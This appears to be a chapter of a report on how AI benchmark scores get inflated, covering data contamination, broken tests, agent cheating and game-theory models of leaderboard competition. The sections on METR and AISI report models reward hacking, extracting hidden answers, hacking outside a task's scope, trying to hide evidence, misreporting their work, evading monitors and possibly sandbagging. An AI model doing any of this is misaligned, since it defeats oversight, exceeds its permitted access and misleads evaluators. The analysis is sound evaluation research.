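Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. The comparison also illustrates the ambiguity, because these runners really were faster in Mexico City, but that leaves open how much faster they would have been at sea level.

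### A fresh copy of a math test

Contamination requires a different check, which is to test models on new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They kept the resulting benchmark, GSM1k, private.

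The team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers to avoid making the new test harder than the original, as had happened with the rebuilt ImageNet. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people, given 15 minutes, solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. If anything, the new test was slightly easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on it.

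Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost accuracy in almost every size and version. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on the new problems as on the original test.

The leading models may have avoided contamination because their developers filtered the training data more carefully. Or they may have seen GSM8K problems but become good enough at mathematics not to need them. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it would be odd for the company to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination can inflate the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, narrowing the gap between them.

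Even the inflated scores reflected some real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size.

Memorized questions seem to explain only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training, and models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K questions tended to drop more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the questions an especially high probability. Its developers may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions indirectly, through the system that rewarded it for correct reasoning steps. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their published training data included a few GSM8K examples.

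GSM1k is a parallel form of GSM8K, so like the parallel form in the 1991 school study, it cannot reveal practice on the same kind of problem. The leading models' good results on GSM1k in 2024 therefore show that they did not depend on the particular questions in GSM8K, but they may still have prepared for questions of that kind.

### Planting the test in the training data

*Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models have no public figures on how much of a test was in their training data. Only people with access to that data can measure this directly.

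Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own models and deliberately leaking the test into the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Models this small solve almost none of these problems without having seen them, so nearly all their successes had to come from the leak.

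Including up to 10 copies of the test in the training text made little difference to the scores, but accuracy jumped close to its maximum at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies would make up about 2% of the training text. Accuracy fell back to almost zero at every level of contamination when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning mathematics they could use on other problems.

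Proof that a model has seen a test does not establish that its score is inflated. Even one copy of the test in the training data made almost all the models better at predicting its text than any amount of clean data should have, according to the team's fitted curves. But it did not help them solve the problems. Similarly, the Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K examples without benefiting.

The effect of a leak also depended on the rest of training. Training on additional new text weakened the models' memory of the test. Tuning on MATH's separate training questions made models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test better at predicting its solutions. It made models that had seen more than 10 copies worse, because they forgot some of what they had memorized. Tune-before-test would therefore have reduced the advantage of heavy contamination, at least in these small models.

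Making a model's word choices more random can also expose memorization. Raising temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can keep a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution, and the risk grows with the solution's length.

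While running these experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program was marking about 30% of MATH's official solutions as wrong. They helped correct the program, but the error may have made some MATH scores from before August 2025 unreliable.

The leading commercial models are much larger than the models in these experiments. Among those tested, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but they also lost that gain more easily when trained further on new text. The number of leaked copies needed to affect scores noticeably could therefore be very different for the leading models.

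### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Evidence about leading models comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python programs. A model gets a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark. Companies across the industry used it to report progress in coding, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

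Progress had slowed by then, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were to blame, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation," a name that appears nowhere in the description.
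- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.

These percentages apply only to the 138 problems that o3 found hard, but 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve those 82 from the description alone, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models were already within a few points of that.

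Contamination can push scores past such a limit. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

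Contamination raises scores more when tests are flawed, because a model trained on the original fix can supply details that the task description leaves out. Wrong labels in ImageNet had a similar effect.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies and found that they could reproduce parts of problems and repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its repair when given only an identification number. The MATH experiments show that such exposure does not necessarily raise scores, and OpenAI did not estimate its overall effect on them.

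The company concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability. The audit best supports that conclusion for the last few points below the ceiling. It gives little reason to doubt that a model scoring 75% is a better programmer than one scoring 30%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Its models could reproduce much less of it from memory, and none could reproduce a complete repair. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. An automated review with a final human check put the figure at 27.4%, and a panel of engineers put it at 34.1%.

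Some of these flaws lower scores, as the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified did, but others raise them. The engineers found that 9.4% of the problems had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, even if the model did not try to cheat. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model could score at most 70% by solving only the sound ones, so at least 10 of the best model's 80 points came from problems that OpenAI considers broken.

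## What happens to scores when the model itself cheats on the test?

The weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro accepted incomplete repairs even from models that were not trying to get around the task. AI agents sometimes do try to. An agent can run commands, read and change files, and often search the web, so it may be able to access the scoring program or the answers.

Cheating happens during the test, and the developer may have tried to prevent it. Contamination and training on the test task happen earlier and depend on what the developer puts in the training data.

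### Why agents cheat when nobody tells them to

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check often decides what earns a reward. Training reinforces whatever passes the check, whether the model wrote a working program or interfered with the check. The interviewer Robert Wiblin says that developers in effect train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem.

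METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, searched models' written reasoning for signs of cheating and found that the models were aware that the behavior was unwanted (*June August 2025 progress report*, 2025). Ignorance of the rules therefore doesn't fully explain the cheating.

Opportunities to cheat have grown as benchmarks have become more realistic. A model taking a written exam can do little except answer the questions. But a working copy of a software project may contain traces of the official solution, and a test that reports a score after every attempt may let an agent work out the hidden answers from the feedback. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a score is misleading only if the test exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the scoring gives credit for the result. Opening a hidden file does not make the score misleading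 if the file has no effect on the agent's answer.

One of their examples is a task that asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. The best possible design, with 60 comparisons, is public. An agent submitted that design with no sign of having tried to derive one itself, and it received full credit. The agent may not have broken any rule, since ordinary searching and file reading can be within a test's rules and still spoil the measurement. Counts of rule-breaking therefore miss some gaming.

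Shao and colleagues used a language model to look for such shortcuts in 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of exposed shortcuts and *reward hacking*, a common technical term for this kind of cheating, in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark, Frontier Science, and 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, where 1 is full credit. Those comparisons come from cases with a known shortcut, so the average distortion across a benchmark could be much smaller.

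Writing new questions protects a benchmark against contamination but does little against a flaw in how the test runs or assigns credit. An agent that can read the scoring program for the old questions can also read it for the new ones.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators counted cheating. They were trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. METR uses a collection of mostly software tasks for this. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more.

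METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol submitted intermediate work designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

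| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest estimate is little more than a long working day, and the highest is almost seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR said none of the three estimates was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

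The disagreement comes from a question that the data can't answer, which is how often Sol would have solved a task honestly when it cheated instead. Let c be the share of runs in which a model cheats, p its success rate in the other runs, and q the share of the cheating runs that it would have solved honestly. Its honest success rate would then be

(1 − c)p + cq

Counting the runs in which a model cheated as failures assumes that it would have solved none of those tasks honestly (q = 0), and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved all of them (q = 1). Dropping them assumes that it would have done as well in those runs as in the rest (q = p). Suppose a model cheats in 30% of its runs on long tasks and succeeds in 40% of the others. Its success rate is 28% if the cheating runs count as failures, 58% if they count as successes, and 40% if they are dropped. If it could have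 honestly solved only a tenth of the tasks on which it cheated, the correct rate would be 31%.

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model's ability if it could have solved any of the tasks it cheated on properly. It also gives a model that cheats often a lower score than an equally able one that does not. The rule is easier to defend if the score is meant to measure how often the model will do the work as instructed, since an employer who asks for a working program has no use for one that passes the tests without working. But a model's time horizon is usually taken as a measure of what the model is able to do.

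Counting cheating as success overestimates the model's ability, unless the model could have solved all the tasks it cheated on. It rewards the model for finding flaws in tests, a skill the tasks were not meant to measure.

Dropping the runs is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which it probably isn't. Wiblin recounts that agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, q is lower than p, and dropping the runs removes many tasks that the model would have failed, which inflates its score. The bias could go the other way if a model also cheated on easy tasks to save effort. In Sol's case, dropping the runs left no data for several long tasks that would have been particularly informative, which explains much of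 the very wide confidence interval.

A time horizon also magnifies disagreements about which runs succeeded. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of eight-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.5. The curve crosses 50% at about 26 hours. If the model succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks, with the same slope, the curve crosses at about 168 hours. Reclassifying a fifth of the runs multiplies the estimate by more than six. The second figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the tasks tested. The longest of these take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

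If METR caught all the cheating and Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, the best estimate would be between 11 and 71 hours. If METR missed some cheating, it counted those runs as honest successes, and even 11.3 hours could be too high.

### What METR relied on instead

METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerously capable. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and so could not fully automate AI research and development. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

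At least one public score points the same way. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, while its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. But scores this close to 100 leave little room to show a large improvement. Other agent benchmarks may also have flaws that a model can exploit, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between, say, a multiple-choice test and a written one. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, the safety report it published with the model, that Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

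Judging a model by the long-term trend is reasonable when the direct measurement fails, because most new models fall near that trend. But a model judged this way cannot count as evidence that the trend continues. Noticing that such a model had departed from the trend would also take strong evidence from elsewhere.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The review probably did not hide the main problem, since the published report is quite unflattering to the model.

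Cheating had already complicated METR's results for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. According to Smith, an AI-generated news report based on an observer's account of the preliminary results, GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure, and its higher score seemed to come from gaming the evaluation. Under the standard rule, the time horizon therefore doubled between GPT-5.4 and Sol. If Sol also lost more runs to cheating than GPT-5.4 did, the rule understates its improvement, and the doubling reflects the two models' cheating as much as their ability.

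Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. The 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes, but a model's position depends on how often it and its rivals cheat. By November 2026, METR had titled its capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

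### Cheating rates for five models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating on tests of hacking skill in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, called a flag, in a simulated computer system. Each task permits hacking within a defined scope. A model cheats if it acts outside that scope or breaks the rules to reach the goal in a way the task should not permit. The researchers did not prompt any model to cheat.

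Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. AISI published a chart of the cheating rates, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
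| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The Decoder gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475. That rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so GPT-5.4 may not cheat more often than the two newer OpenAI models. If the other models had about as many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is roughly three standard errors and probably real. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, but repeated runs on the same task are likely to have similar results, which would make the true margins wider.

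The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

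An attempt to cheat does not necessarily raise a score. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability evaluations to keep cheating out of the results, and to the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. The rates in the table therefore measure how often the models tried to cheat, and a rate of 14% does not mean that a model's score is 14 points too high.

AISI's ranking of the models seems to conflict with METR's finding that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested. METR did not publish its rates, so the size of the disagreement is unclear, and chance could explain the 1.5-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Sol in AISI's data. But even if the two models cheat equally often on AISI's tasks, Sol apparently cheated more often on METR's.

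The tasks may explain much of the difference. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, where hidden tests and reference solutions are natural targets for cheating. AISI's tasks allow hacking, and an action often counts as cheating only because it goes beyond the permitted scope. A model that respects one kind of limit may ignore the other. METR also believes that its prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The detection methods differ too, and each will catch some kinds of cheating more easily than others.

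How often a model cheats thus depends on both the model and the test, as does the effect of a leaked question. Evaluators cannot use a model's cheating rate on one benchmark to correct its score on another. From one model to another, G in the score equation can rise on one benchmark and fall on the next, which can change how the two models rank even if nobody has trained either model for either test.

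### Does cheating rise with capability?

More capable models could cheat more often or less often. They are better at finding flaws in a test, but they also solve more tasks properly, so they need those flaws less often to pass. If evaluators then switch to harder tasks, the models will need them more often again.

AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. Its results for five models fit that view. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of attempted cheating, although Claude Mythos has a longer time horizon than Sol under METR's standard rule. Both of Anthropic's models had lower rates than all three of OpenAI's. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a relation, but the results don't suggest a strong one.

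OpenAI's own tests show how much can change from one model to the next. For the Sol system card, the company had Sol respond in place of earlier models in real past conversations. In about 0.25% of cases involving coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer reports that Sol misbehaved in such ways far more often than GPT-5.5. The measure includes more than cheating, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. But OpenAI says Sol misbehaved because it was too eager to finish tasks and interpreted what the user allowed too loosely, and both of these would also lead to cheating.

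After OpenAI's models tried to break into the hosting company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and the next-generation GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0%. A more capable model can therefore cheat far less, at least on a test of this kind.

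It is harder to tell how far that improvement extends. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI knew which behavior had embarrassed it and had good reason to train against it. A test for cheating is also a benchmark, and a model can learn to behave well in situations that resemble the test without becoming more honest elsewhere. A cheating rate of zero on one such test would be more convincing if the model also had low rates on tests that the developer had not designed.

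Its successor gives some reason for caution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this sort, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. A model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use.

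### When the detected rate falls

The detected rate of cheating is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheating that evaluators catch. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs and a monitor catches 16. Its successor cheats in 24 of 100 runs, but the monitor catches only 9. The detected rate falls from 16% to 9%, although cheating increases.

The score can rise at the same time. Suppose both models succeed in half of their honest runs, the evaluators count detected cheating as failure, and all the undetected cheating succeeds. The first model scores 44%, from 40 honest successes and 4 undetected cheats. The second scores 53%, from 38 honest successes and 15 undetected cheats. Readers would conclude that the second model is more capable and better behaved, when it is equally capable and cheats more.

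Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said forbidden actions were permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

Models' written reasoning is also an incomplete record. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cheating cases, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorized actions in 40% of cases. Models sometimes went ahead even after considering whether an action would be cheating.

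AISI used a language model to examine both the reasoning and the actions, which catches more cheating than examining the reasoning alone. To estimate how many cases this monitor missed, the researchers tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found. This check cannot show how often the monitor misses cheating that people would also miss, so AISI presents its rates as lower bounds.

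If a developer trains a model by penalizing it for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may stop mentioning them without taking fewer. A monitor that relied on that reasoning would then wrongly record a big improvement. METR considers it good safety practice that OpenAI does not train against the written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on models to conceal their intentions.

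Even so, OpenAI's models have become harder to interpret in some respects. Apollo Research, a safety organization that tested Sol before release, found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol might have been worse at recognizing tests, or it might have recognized them without saying so, which the system card acknowledges is possible. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning, according to the system card Mowshowitz quotes.

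A model that recognizes a test can also score too low. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized some evaluations of dangerous biological knowledge and held back. He suspects this partly because outside evaluators disagreed about whether the model had improved. This is a guess, and the evaluations differed in other ways that could explain the disagreement. If he is right, the same model could score too high on tests that reward success and too low on tests where success looks dangerous.

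Detected cheating rates can also rise because monitors improve, even if new models cheat no more often than older ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions improvements to the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Some of Sol's record could come from such improvements, although METR does not say how much its methods changed between the models it compared. Running the current monitor on saved runs of older models would show how much of the increase comes from better detection.

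METR considered Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR says a conventional evaluation before release cannot determine whether a model has become more honest or better at hiding misbehavior, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

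## Why does the balance between gaming and improvement shift?

Developers decide how much practice material to give a model, how carefully to keep leaked questions out of its training data, and how many versions to test before publishing one. They will probably game more when doing so has greater benefits or fewer drawbacks, so the amount of gaming can change between model generations even if developers' honesty doesn't. Researchers have begun to study these decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

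### A leaderboard as a contest

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) describe benchmarking as a two-stage game in *Leaderboard Incentives*. First, the leaderboard designer announces how much task-specific training, if any, every model will get before the test. Then the developers simultaneously choose how much benchmark-specific training to add themselves. The developers know how capable each model is, but the designer does not.

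A model's score is v(θ, t + e), where θ is its ability, t is the training that the designer gives every model and e is the training that its developer adds. This training raises the score and leaves ability unchanged, so in this model it is all gaming. The designer ranks the models by score, and the developer of the model in place r receives a reward R_r, such as publicity or customers. The developer's payoff is

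R_r − c(e)

where c(e) is the cost of the added training. The results depend on four assumptions:

- Each further unit of training costs a developer at least as much as the one before.
- Of two models with the same amount of training, the abler one scores higher.
- Training has diminishing returns, and the score approaches a limit.
- The extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

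To check the last three assumptions, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and used size as a stand-in for ability. The results fit the assumptions. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model needed more extra training to match the 7-billion-parameter model at 88% accuracy than at 86%. But one company made all these models and presumably prepared them in much the same way. If the models came from different companies, a weaker one might have much better practice material, and the fourth assumption could fail.

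### Why the contest never settles

In a *pure-strategy Nash equilibrium*, nobody chooses at random and nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Chen and colleagues proved that if a leaderboard has such an equilibrium, its ranking follows ability and no developer does any benchmark-specific training. The developer of the weakest model comes last in any such equilibrium, so it saves money by skipping this training. The second-weakest model then stays ahead without the training, so its developer skips it too, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger model in turn.

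This outcome is often unstable too. If a developer can overtake the model ranked just above its own for less than the higher rank is worth, it will, and then no pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

Suppose two models would score 80 and 79 without gaming. Each added point costs $1 million, first place is worth $5 million more than second, and ties go to the stronger model. The weaker model's developer spends slightly more than $1 million to take the lead, and its rival spends enough to take it back. This continues until the stronger model reaches 84, at a cost of $4 million. Passing it would now cost the weaker model's developer more than $5 million, so that developer spends nothing. The stronger model's developer can then stop gaming too, because 80 beats 79, and the cycle can start again.

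The two developers can reach a stable outcome only if they choose their spending at random. In this example, each would spend nothing a fifth of the time and otherwise aim for a score between 80 and 84, with every score equally likely. The weaker model would come first 48% of the time, even though both developers know that it is weaker. In general, if closing the gap costs d and first place is worth V more than second, the weaker model comes first with probability

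½(1 − (d/V)²)

as long as d is less than V. The table applies this to different gaps in ability, with the prize still at $5 million.

| Gap in ability (points) | Weaker model comes first | Average gaming by weaker model (points) | Average gaming by stronger model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 42% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 or more | never | 0 | 0 |

Rivals game benchmarks more when they are closer in ability, and the weaker one always games more than the stronger. Chen and colleagues expect the worst problems on benchmarks where models score close together. These include nearly solved benchmarks, such as MMLU, and new ones so hard that every model does badly, such as Humanity's Last Exam when it first came out. By this reasoning, a benchmark is most exposed to gaming at the beginning and end of its useful life.

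The spread of rewards across ranks also matters. If only first place counts, the pressure is greatest at the top, and if buyers consider the top ten models, it is greatest around tenth place. If rewards decline gradually, moving up one place is worth little. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who care about how often their models beat others, a reward that rises smoothly with performance. In this model, investments can settle if returns diminish quickly enough, but they can fail to settle when a tiny lead wins almost every comparison, because the reward is then nearly all-or-nothing.

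### What equal tuning changes

Tune-before-test gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring. Overtaking another model then takes more extra training, because the models have already had the most useful part of it. Chen and colleagues estimate that without tuning, 18 training steps would be enough to change the order of the Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande. After every model has been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would take at least 384,668 more. If no higher place is worth that much training, doing no extra training becomes the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and the models rank by ability.

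The shape of the learning curves explains most of this increase. In the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted, the log-odds of a model's score, rescaled between its floor and its ceiling, rise with the logarithm of its training. A weaker model therefore has to multiply its training by a fixed factor to catch up, rather than add a fixed number of steps. If 18 steps close the gap when neither model has been tuned, the factor is 19, because the count starts at one. Once both models have had 3,000 steps of tuning, the same factor requires about 54,000 more steps (19 × 3,001 − 3,001). The published estimate is even higher, probably because the stronger models also gained more from practice and had higher ceilings.

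A little tuning may be enough to deter gaming. In another example, Chen and colleagues suppose that a higher place is worth as much as 1,000 steps of training. They find that about four steps of tuning, ignoring a constant factor, would deter even the two models most likely to change places.

The training takes too little computing power to deter a large company that wants a better place on an important leaderboard. The figure of 384,668 steps, extrapolated from the fitted curves, amounts to about 3 million examples at eight per step. If each example has 30 tokens, training a model with 7 billion parameters on them takes around 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain Llama 3 8B. Any deterrent would have to come from a shortage of new practice material or from the ceiling on what practice can achieve.

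Tuning would also be less effective against leaked answers. A model that has memorized the test can score far above the limit that practice would allow, which violates the third assumption. Chen and colleagues add that tuned scores may partly reflect how well a model adapts during the test. Their analysis also leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about rivals, which are both common on real leaderboards.

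### Creative and mechanistic effort

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, developers can raise their scores but not their models' ability. In *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), contestants can do both. The contestants are people, such as job applicants or entrants in a machine learning contest, who differ in expertise and know only their own. Each divides effort between *creative* work, such as finding a new approach to a problem, and *mechanistic* work, such as trying out many standard settings. Average performance is the sum of what the two kinds of work produce. Creative work is more productive for people with more expertise, while mechanistic work is equally productive for everyone and becomes more productive as AI tools improve.

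The contest organizer wants creative work but sees only the total of creative and mechanistic work. This resembles the score equation, with creative work in place of ability and mechanistic work in place of gaming.

In a simple version of the model, a contestant's score is θ√a + g√b, where a is creative effort, b is mechanistic effort, θ is expertise and g is the productivity of mechanistic work, which rises as that work gets easier. A contestant with one unit of effort gets the highest possible score, √(θ² + g²), by putting a fraction g²/(θ² + g²) of it into mechanistic work. Mechanistic work then accounts for the same fraction of the score. The table compares a novice with expertise 1 and an expert with expertise 2.

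| Productivity of mechanistic work | Mechanistic share of novice's score | Mechanistic share of expert's score | Expert's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 1.5% |

When the productivity of mechanistic work doubles from 1 to 2, the novice's score rises by 58% although the novice has learned nothing. In the last row, the expert still leads, but a little bad luck would erase that lead.

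Qiu and colleagues proved that, in the full model, even the best contestants do only mechanistic work once its productivity passes a certain threshold. Everyone then performs equally well on average, so the ranking is pure chance. When productivity is below a second, lower threshold, more expert contestants always perform better on average. Between the two thresholds, scores distinguish the strong contestants from one another but not the weak ones.

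This depends on AI helping only with mechanistic work. If AI tools made creative work more productive too, mechanistic work would not necessarily crowd it out. Qiu and colleagues also note that AI may help people learn, which would raise the upper threshold, or erode their skills, which would lower it.

When people compete for a prize, the weakest contestants do more mechanistic work than people doing the same task without a prize, but no more creative work. Those in the middle do more of both. Qiu and colleagues call the weakest contestants' response performance manipulation. They find that larger gaps between the prizes for consecutive places make it less common, because contestants aim higher, mechanistic work brings diminishing returns, and more of them turn to creative work.

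This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who find that large differences in reward cause gaming. But by Qiu and colleagues' definition, a contestant who adds a little creative work and a lot of mechanistic work is not manipulating, so bigger prizes could reduce the number of manipulators and still increase the total amount of mechanistic work. The developers in *Leaderboard Incentives* also have no option to do creative work. For AI companies, the effect of higher stakes probably depends on whether they can improve their models' real ability before the next release or only prepare them better for the benchmark.

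To test their model, Qiu and colleagues examined 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. They used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in the code that contestants had chosen to share. Extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names, to help estimate their age and social status, counted as creative, while taking the logarithm of a variable counted as mechanistic.

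| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Creative techniques per script | 1.87 | 0.85 |
| Mechanistic techniques per script | 15.95 | 12.92 |

Within the same contest, experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques than other participants, but the two groups did not clearly differ in their use of mechanistic ones. Each creative technique was associated with a gain of about 0.86 points, compared with only 0.05 for each mechanistic technique, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection scores 100.

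These results support the claim that expertise matters mainly for creative work. They don't test the predicted collapse, because all the contests took place before ChatGPT. The counts are also rough. A stronger language model confirmed only 63% of the techniques first labeled creative. Only about 3% of the contest entries came with public code, and Kaggle's expert rating depends on the popularity of a person's shared code, which may not reflect skill.

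Mechanistic work, such as finding better settings by trial and error, isn't always gaming either. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in Kaggle contests, so a contestant who tunes settings this way usually ends up with a model that really does predict better. Such tuning is gaming only if the organizer wanted something more, such as a method that also works on other problems.

### When everyone contaminates

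Developers can also leave leaked test questions in their training data. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English language models trained at the research institute Inria. The team decided not to search for and remove benchmark questions, because it would have to compare its models with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly.

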